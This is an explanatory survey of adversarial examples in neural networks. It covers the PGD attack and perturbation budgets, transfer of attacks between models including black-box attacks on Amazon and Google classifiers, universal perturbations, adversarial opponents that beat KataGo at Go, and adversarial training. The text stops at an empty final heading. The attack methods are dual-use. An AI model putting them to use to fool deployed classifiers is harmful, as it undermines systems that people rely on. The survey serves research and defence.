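# Adversarial examples and other unexplained behaviours that deep neural networks share

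## What adversarial examples are and what there is to explain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), the notes to an MIT lecture, shows a picture of a pig that a neural network recognises correctly. After an attacker adds a faint pattern that a viewer cannot see, the network labels the picture an airliner. Such altered pictures often fool other networks too, including ones with a different design and different training data.

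Researchers have known of this weakness in deep neural networks since 2013. They have found it in systems that process speech, text and computer files, though most of the work concerns images. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but no explanation is generally accepted. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still call its origins "mysterious" in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Adversarial examples are the most closely studied of several odd behaviours that recur across networks and have no obvious counterpart in human perception.

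### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. The classifier uses this list to compute a score for each possible class, and returns the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of simple operations, and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines what those operations compute. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another.

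A loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers this loss on labelled examples. That direction comes from a gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight.

The same calculus gives a gradient with respect to the input. It has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the entry for a pixel's red value is positive, making the pixel slightly redder raises the loss slightly, and making it slightly less red lowers the loss.

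An attacker needs little more than this. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. Mądry and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the rules permit. An untargeted attack, as here, accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, airliner for instance, and so lowers the loss for that label. Both versions assume that the attacker knows the weights.

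### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on $\delta$, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the image of the pig with one of an airliner. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and stating it requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two most common are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

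How much a given budget allows depends on the images, most of which come from three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in grey, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is far larger and more varied. Its standard version has a thousand classes, and networks commonly read its colour photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

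The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker independently change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128.

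*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant networks, uses both this budget and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. The L2 budget allows a different kind of change because it can be spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, moving each by a little over 2 levels out of 255, or concentrated on a single number, moving it by half its range.

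Norms are a convenient way to limit how much an attack changes an image, because anyone can check whether it stayed within the limit, but they don't always match what people see. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a very large L∞ change that no viewer would notice, and small shifts and rotations do fool networks. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small L∞ and L2 changes as necessary but not sufficient.

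### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, its untargeted form performs gradient ascent on the loss. Under an L∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry. Move every number in the image by a small step $\alpha$, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative.
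4. Return any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the allotted steps run out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compress this into one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

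Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $\Pi$ is the projection in step 4, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point. Take the red value of 120 again, with a step of 2 levels and a gradient that stays positive. It goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128; the fifth step would give 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. The sign in step 3 makes sense because an L∞ budget gives every number the same allowance, so it pays to use the allowance everywhere, even where the slope is gentle. (The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ and stops.)

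The loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and a hill-climbing method such as PGD could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They concede that there could be a much higher, isolated peak that gradient methods do not find.

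### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on some of those images. An attack with a badly chosen step size can make a fragile network appear robust. Croce and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two self-adjusting versions of PGD and one method that uses no gradients. They count an image as correct only if all four attacks fail.

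Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0 per cent at 8/255.

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. At each round the procedure attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. In symbols, an attacker's maximum sits inside the trainer's minimum:

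$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. The method raises robust accuracy substantially but leaves it well below accuracy on clean images.

### The discovery

Two groups reached the phenomenon in 2013 from different directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, recount what they expected: to turn one class into another, they thought, they would have to change the background of the picture or the shape of the object. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label,

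$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = \text{the chosen label}$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they tried, from small ones for MNIST to AlexNet, the network whose ImageNet results in 2012 had set off the boom in deep learning. They coined the term "adversarial examples".

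The other group came from computer security, where researchers had shown in 2004 that spammers could evade linear filters by changing a few words. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better, and in early 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack suited linear classifiers, and that their own group asked what would happen if the attacker followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient instead.

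*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) describes an attack that is already close to PGD: it takes gradient steps and projects back to within a maximum distance of the original input. The attack defeated neural networks and support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. A linear detector of malicious PDF files almost always failed after the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords to a file.

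There are two ways to pose the problem, one from each line of work. Szegedy and colleagues fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces it, while Biggio's group fixes the size of the change and looks for the most confident wrong answer. PGD and robust accuracy follow the second approach.

### Noise, ordinary errors and real changes

Whether a change fools a network depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, and a random direction is almost never adversarial. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST. When they added random noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read, the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. On adversarial examples, in which the digits remained perfectly legible, it scored 0 per cent. A general sensitivity to disturbance therefore doesn't explain why adversarial examples work.

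Adversarial examples also differ from ordinary test errors. The CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy misclassifies about one unaltered image in twenty, and often such an image is blurred or shows an unusual view. An attacker can slightly alter any of the other nineteen, including the clearest, so that the network misclassifies it. High test accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will correctly classify slightly altered versions of the images it gets right.

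Some changes alter the true class of an image, so a network is right to change its answer. At 8/255, an altered CIFAR-10 image looks like the original. At 32/255, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), the changes are plainly visible and in many cases change what a person would call the picture. When Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 by following only their classifier's gradient, the classifier took the result for a 7, though it barely resembled one. When they added a term that pulled the image towards real examples of 7, the result looked like a blend of the two digits. The classifier was wrong about the first image, but people could disagree about the correct label for the second. Researchers choose small budgets to avoid such cases, and they assume that the true label is unchanged without checking each image.

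### Five questions for any explanation

Adversarial examples exist in nearly all networks, partly because nobody trained the networks to resist them. Mądry and colleagues argue in their lecture notes that this fragility should surprise nobody, since standard training minimises the average loss on natural images, with no attacker involved. But this doesn't explain why the failure is so regular, because standard training doesn't demand tolerance of random noise either, yet networks acquire a good deal of it. Depth can't fully explain the failure either. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, list among the early findings that shallow softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, is also vulnerable.

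**Why are the perturbations so small?** A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 is enough to push a CIFAR-10 image into another class. By comparison, two images of that size made of random pixels lie about 22.6 apart. Natural images lie closer together than that, but still much farther apart than 0.5. The decision boundary must therefore pass very near almost every natural image, and an explanation has to account for why it does.

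In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) ask why a perturbation that makes a network classify a picture of a cat as guacamole does not look green and mushy. To a person, the perturbation usually looks like random noise. But actual random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the network, so the perturbation must contain some structure that the network responds to and people do not see.

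**Why do adversarial examples transfer between networks?** An image altered to fool one network often fools others that have a different architecture or were trained on a different part of the same dataset. Accidental flaws unique to each network would not explain this, so the cause must lie at least partly in something the networks share, such as their data, their training method or the geometry of the space in which images lie.

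The evidence that people are not fooled by adversarial examples is weaker than it looks, because nobody can compute a gradient through the human visual system, and so nobody has run on a person the test that ordinary networks fail. Salvatore and colleagues first write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, then make the safer claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Even that claim has exceptions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which images designed to fool networks also misled people who had little time to look. A theory that attributes fragility to the number of pixels must either explain why people are not fooled or predict that they have adversarial examples that nobody has yet been able to compute.

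## Attacks that transfer from one network to another

An attack transfers when an adversarial example computed on one model, the source, also fools another, the target. This matters for security because an attacker who cannot read the target's weights can train a substitute and attack that instead. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a simple substitute on the answers. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19 per cent of the attacked inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent. Studying which attacks transfer between which models also helps show what the models have in common.

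### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also succeed on the target. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count only images that both models classified correctly before the attack. In symbols, for a source $f$ and a target $g$,

$$T(f \to g) = \frac{\#\{x : f(x)=g(x)=y,\; f(x+\delta_x)\neq y,\; g(x+\delta_x)\neq y\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=g(x)=y,\; f(x+\delta_x)\neq y\}}$$

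where $y$ is the correct label of $x$, $\delta_x$ is the perturbation computed on $f$ for that image, and # counts images. Without this filter, every mistake that the target would have made anyway counts as transfer. Many papers use looser measures, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

The target may differ from the source in four ways:

- It started training from different random weights.
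- It learned from different training data.
- It has a different architecture.
- It uses a different learning method altogether, such as a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests.

Experiments rarely isolate one of these. A network trained on new data, for example, normally starts from new random weights too.

### The first tests

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first transfer tests on small MNIST networks. They trained several models on the same images, found the smallest perturbations that fooled each one, and tested the perturbed images on the others. Images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units in 20.3 per cent of cases, but only 6.6 per cent transferred in the other direction. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so even the lower rate reflects real transfer.

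Other figures from the same test are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. One linear classifier misclassified 21.1 per cent of the images altered to fool the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21 per cent of the unaltered ones.

To test whether transfer depends on shared training images, the group split the MNIST training set into two separate halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third, the same shape as one of the first two, on the other. They then attacked test images both with the smallest perturbation that fooled the source network and with an enlarged version of it. The table gives the target network's error rate. Each cell except those for noise has two figures, because either network can be the source.

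| What differs between source and target | Smallest attack | Enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Both | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest attacks had an L2 norm of about 1.7 and transferred between architectures only occasionally, while attacks enlarged to 2.8 almost always transferred. The smallest successful attack stops just beyond the source network's decision boundary, so it fails on the target network whenever that network's boundary is slightly further out. Changing the training images reduced transfer much more than changing the architecture did, but even with different images, the enlarged attacks caused roughly ten times as many errors as noise did.

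### Other learning methods

Papernot and colleagues extended the comparison to five learning methods on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images). They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks transferred between the logistic regression models at rates above 94 per cent, and between the neural networks at rates of at least 49 per cent. They transferred less often between models of the other three kinds.

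Transfer between methods was just as uneven. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43 per cent of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent. Part of this spread comes from the attacks, because the method for attacking decision trees changed images only about a tenth as much as the others. The results still rule out any explanation of transfer that depends on depth or on how neural networks learn.

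### Large networks and chosen labels

MNIST is an easy dataset, and models trained on it might resemble one another more than models trained on harder tasks do. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested five large ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which have other designs. The test used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly.

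Untargeted attacks computed on one network fooled each of the others on 61 to 95 per cent of the images. Attacks did not transfer much better between networks with similar architectures. Examples made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples made for the deepest ResNet did.

These attacks were large, however. The root-mean-square change per colour value was about 23 levels out of 255, whereas the usual ImageNet budget lets each value change by at most 4 levels. Attacks with a root-mean-square change below 2 levels still fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

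Targeted attacks, in which the group aimed for a chosen label, gave a very different result. The source network returned that label every time, but the other networks returned it for only 0 to 4 per cent of the images. Larger perturbations did not raise that rate, though the attacks still caused other errors in those networks.

Liu and colleagues then computed attacks on four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. The idea was that a perturbation that works on several models is less likely to exploit a quirk of any one of them. In simplified form, the attack solves

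$$\min_{\delta} \; -\log \left( \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \, p_i(\text{target} \mid x+\delta) \right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the chosen label, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The fifth network now returned the chosen label for 11 to 46 per cent of the images, at a somewhat larger distortion of about 30 levels. The rate was 38 to 46 per cent when the fifth network was a ResNet, but only 24 per cent for VGG-16 and 11 per cent for GoogLeNet. Since the attacks on a ResNet had drawn on two other ResNets, some of that success probably reflects family resemblance. Untargeted attacks built on four networks left the fifth with an accuracy of at most 6 per cent, and did so with less distortion than the single-network attacks.

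The group also examined why the attacks transferred, and found that the gradients of the five networks at the same image were almost at right angles to one another. Each network's steepest route to an error is therefore nearly useless for finding another's. The size of the attacks may explain much of why they transfer anyway. If a decision boundary were flat, a step whose direction had a cosine of 0.1 with the shortest route would have to travel ten times the shortest distance to reach the boundary, which a large attack could do but a tiny one could not.

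Liu and colleagues moved one photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped where each of five networks stopped labelling it correctly. The five boundaries nearly coincided. Only VGG-16 also had a small region of wrong answers close to the original image, and an attack that ended there would fool VGG-16 but not the other four networks.

### Universal perturbations

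So far, each perturbation has been made for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's answer on most images. They required

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\left[f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images to be fooled. The algorithm starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a set of training images. If the current perturbation already changes the network's answer on an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that carries the image across the decision boundary, adds this to the perturbation, and projects the total back to within the budget. It passes through the set repeatedly until the perturbation fools enough of the images.

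The group used 10,000 ImageNet images to build perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. When tested on 50,000 images not used to build them, the perturbations changed the answers of six networks 78 to 94 per cent of the time. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30 per cent of new images.

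The same perturbations also worked across architectures, changing 39 to 74 per cent of answers on networks other than the source. Those made for VGG-19 changed more than 53 per cent of answers on every other network. These rates include changes to answers that were already wrong, so they are not transfer rates in the strict sense. A universal perturbation changed the answers of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, on about 85 per cent of images, while a random one with the same L2 norm changed them on 10 per cent.

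Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trace this to regularities in the decision boundary. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's answer. Such a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows how the boundary is tilted near that image. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images, rather than spreading evenly through that space as they would if the tilts were unrelated. A perturbation in a random direction within the subspace's 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on 38 per cent of new images, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction from the whole space.

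The decision boundary tilts in a limited number of ways near all the images, which explains how one perturbation can fool the network on many of them. This does not explain why the boundary has that structure, or why other architectures should share it. A network can also have several very different universal perturbations, since five for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1.

### The space of shared attacks

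If an image can be attacked in many directions, two models are more likely to share some of them. Tramèr and colleagues tried to count these directions by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raised the loss enough to change the source model's answer. They then checked how many also fooled the target model.

A short calculation limits how many such directions exist. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, with gradient $g$, and must rise by $\gamma$ to change the answer. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ achieves this if the cosine between it and the gradient is at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\varepsilon \|g\|)$. For directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines cannot add up to more than 1. The number of directions $k$ therefore satisfies

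$$k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 \|g\|^2}{\gamma^2}$$

For instance, if a cosine of 0.2 is enough, there can be up to 25 directions. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this limit can be reached if it does not exceed the number of input dimensions.

In tests on two fully connected MNIST networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, an average of 44.28 attack directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source in 99 per cent of cases and the target in 89 per cent. Two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, shared far fewer directions. Only 2.24 of the source's 15.18 transferred.

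The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from one pair of simple networks and one attack budget, an L2 norm of 5. That budget is about three times the size of the smallest attacks that Szegedy and colleagues needed on MNIST. By the formula, doubling the budget would quadruple the maximum number of attack directions for the source network, so the count depends on the budget as well as the networks.

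The group also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. Moving from an MNIST image in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The boundaries of most pairs of models were similarly close in random directions and in directions that led towards an image of another class. An attack that goes slightly past the source network's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too, as happened when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their attacks.

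Such closeness may come partly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues made an attack without using any model. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted every test digit along it towards the other class. The digits remained easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network. Some attack directions are thus present in the data before any training, but they account for only part of the weakness of convolutional networks.

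### Alignment in the first steps of training

In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) found that the adversarial directions of two networks can line up earlier than expected if shared vulnerability comes from learning the same patterns. In that case, the directions should converge as the networks learn. BenShmuel gave two fully connected networks different random weights, trained them to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every training step.

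Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one step, in which each network processed a different batch of 128 images, it fell below 40 degrees. Both networks still had an accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than chance. One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth. The same early alignment appeared in convolutional networks and in a VGG network trained on two ImageNet classes.

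BenShmuel proposes that the first update pushes the weights attached to different units in similar directions, even in separate networks trained on separate images. If the update is large compared with the initial random weights, it outweighs them, and the adversarial directions then depend mainly on the update. The effect is stronger with Adam, a widely used training method that takes especially large first steps, than with plain gradient descent.

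The experiment, though, measures angles between the networks' attack directions, not how many attacks succeed. BenShmuel also converted angles above 90 degrees to their mirror image below 90, so opposite directions count as aligned, even though an attack pointing the opposite way would make the target more confident in the right answer. The result is best taken as a warning that the training procedure can make two networks' attack directions similar before either network has learned anything useful.

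### Where transfer fails

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without being vulnerable to the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an altered version of MNIST containing only 3s and 7s. On the original digits, more than 60 per cent of attacks transferred between a linear classifier and a quadratic one (which can also use products of pairs of pixels). They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, giving the pair opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

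The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic classifier could use this product, but the linear one could not and still relied on the shape of the digit. Small perturbations still fooled both classifiers, but attacks made for one did not work on the other. Attacks therefore transfer only if two models rely on some of the same patterns. The example is artificial, but Preetum Nakkiran has since constructed non-transferring attacks on ordinary image networks. Other researchers have reproduced transfer in toy models small enough to inspect.

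Whether an attack transfers also depends on the method used to make it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that, on ImageNet, the attacks that adversarial training defended against least well were also less likely to transfer. A network's vulnerability to attacks made for other models can therefore be a poor guide to its vulnerability to attacks made for it.

### Losing patterns in Go

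As with images, strings of text optimised against one language model can work on others. Transfer is especially well documented in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a search to look ahead. It learned by playing against itself.

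Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Such an opponent resembles an adversarial example in that it steers a highly capable system into errors that people easily avoid. It is not one in the strict sense, because it plays ordinary legal moves and has no perturbation budget.

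The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, but a simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained a second opponent against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

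This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and 4,096 per move is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. But the opponent loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for such a weak player. The underlying pattern transferred far better when people used it. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to build the rings unaided. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players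 have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs evidently share the weakness, but the automated opponent's exact moves are tuned to KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. After more training, however, the opponent used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

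Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether longer or broader efforts would do better. KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training, but a newly trained opponent beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. With more search, at 65,536 visits, the rate fell to 27 per cent, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Another opponent beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The team also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

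They then trained KataGo over nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat it and it learned to beat the opponent. With a little search, the final version reliably defeated all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repeated training had made attacks harder but had not removed the weakness. The rings in these attacks varied in size and position. People found the variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it learned from one variant to the next.

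The affected programs all appear to use convolutional networks, and KataGo's developer suggested that such networks judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals. The original opponent, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. A human expert also beat it with a ring, in a game published on *Adversarial policies in Go*.

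Convolution alone therefore cannot be the cause, although architecture may affect how severe the weakness is. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers and significantly lowers the attack's average success rate from 70.44 per cent. Tseng and colleagues note that this network remains vulnerable to some ring positions. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never have to learn how rings work. Their own transformer also learned by self-play, so their experiment did not test this explanation.

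## Training networks against attacks: gains, costs and limits

Training KataGo against its attackers made it harder to beat but did not make it safe from attack. Adversarial training of image classifiers has had much the same result. Attacks on these classifiers have a fixed perturbation budget, so researchers can measure how much the training has helped.

### How the training works

Adversarial training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget. This highest loss, written $\phi(\theta)$ for a single image, looks awkward to reduce, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues get round the difficulty with a classical result, Danskin's theorem. If $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation for the current weights, then

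$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The trainer can therefore find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the attacked image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neither assumption quite holds, because common network units have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. The case for the method therefore rests partly on the group's experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

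The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign method, it classified 95.1 per cent of images correctly under that attack, more than its 90.3 per cent on clean images. Under PGD it scored 0 per cent, because it had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces. The same architecture trained with seven-step PGD scored 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5 per cent after ordinary training.

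The network also has to be large, because its decision boundary must avoid the whole box of permitted changes around each image. Small networks that could learn MNIST digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when the group trained them with PGD.

On MNIST, a larger network still classified 89.3 per cent of digits correctly under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which set every pixel below some threshold to zero. If a pixel was far enough below the threshold, the attack could not raise it enough to change the filter's output. This thresholding suits MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but not colour photographs. When the group built similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled them on every test image.

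### Why it costs so much

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in one training step. Their unit is the forward pass, in which a network computes its output once. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about two more units, so an ordinary step takes about three.

A TRADES training step with ten rounds of PGD takes about 27 units of compute, where one unit is a forward pass. Each round needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the image, so the ten rounds take 20 units. The attack also needs one forward pass on the clean image. The weight update takes the other six units because it uses both the clean and the attacked image. The TRADES loss penalises wrong answers on the clean image and any difference between the network's outputs on the two versions.

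Each step therefore takes about nine times as much computation, and the best results also need larger networks and far more images. Faster methods exist but can fail abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast method its authors know of collapses in half its runs. With a safeguard, the method did not collapse in any of its four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation.

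### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked promising but failed against stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it in 2016, and a year later they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

A common fault in defences was gradient masking, which Durgule (2026) describes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* as hiding gradients without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Misclassified images may still be as close to the original as before, and an attacker can find them by attacking a substitute network or by trying changes and watching the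 output.

AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, was developed in response to such failures. According to Croce and colleagues, it lowered almost all the robustness figures that defenders had originally published. RobustBench excludes defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks. Because designers could still tune a defence to withstand AutoAttack, RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular network.

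### The best results

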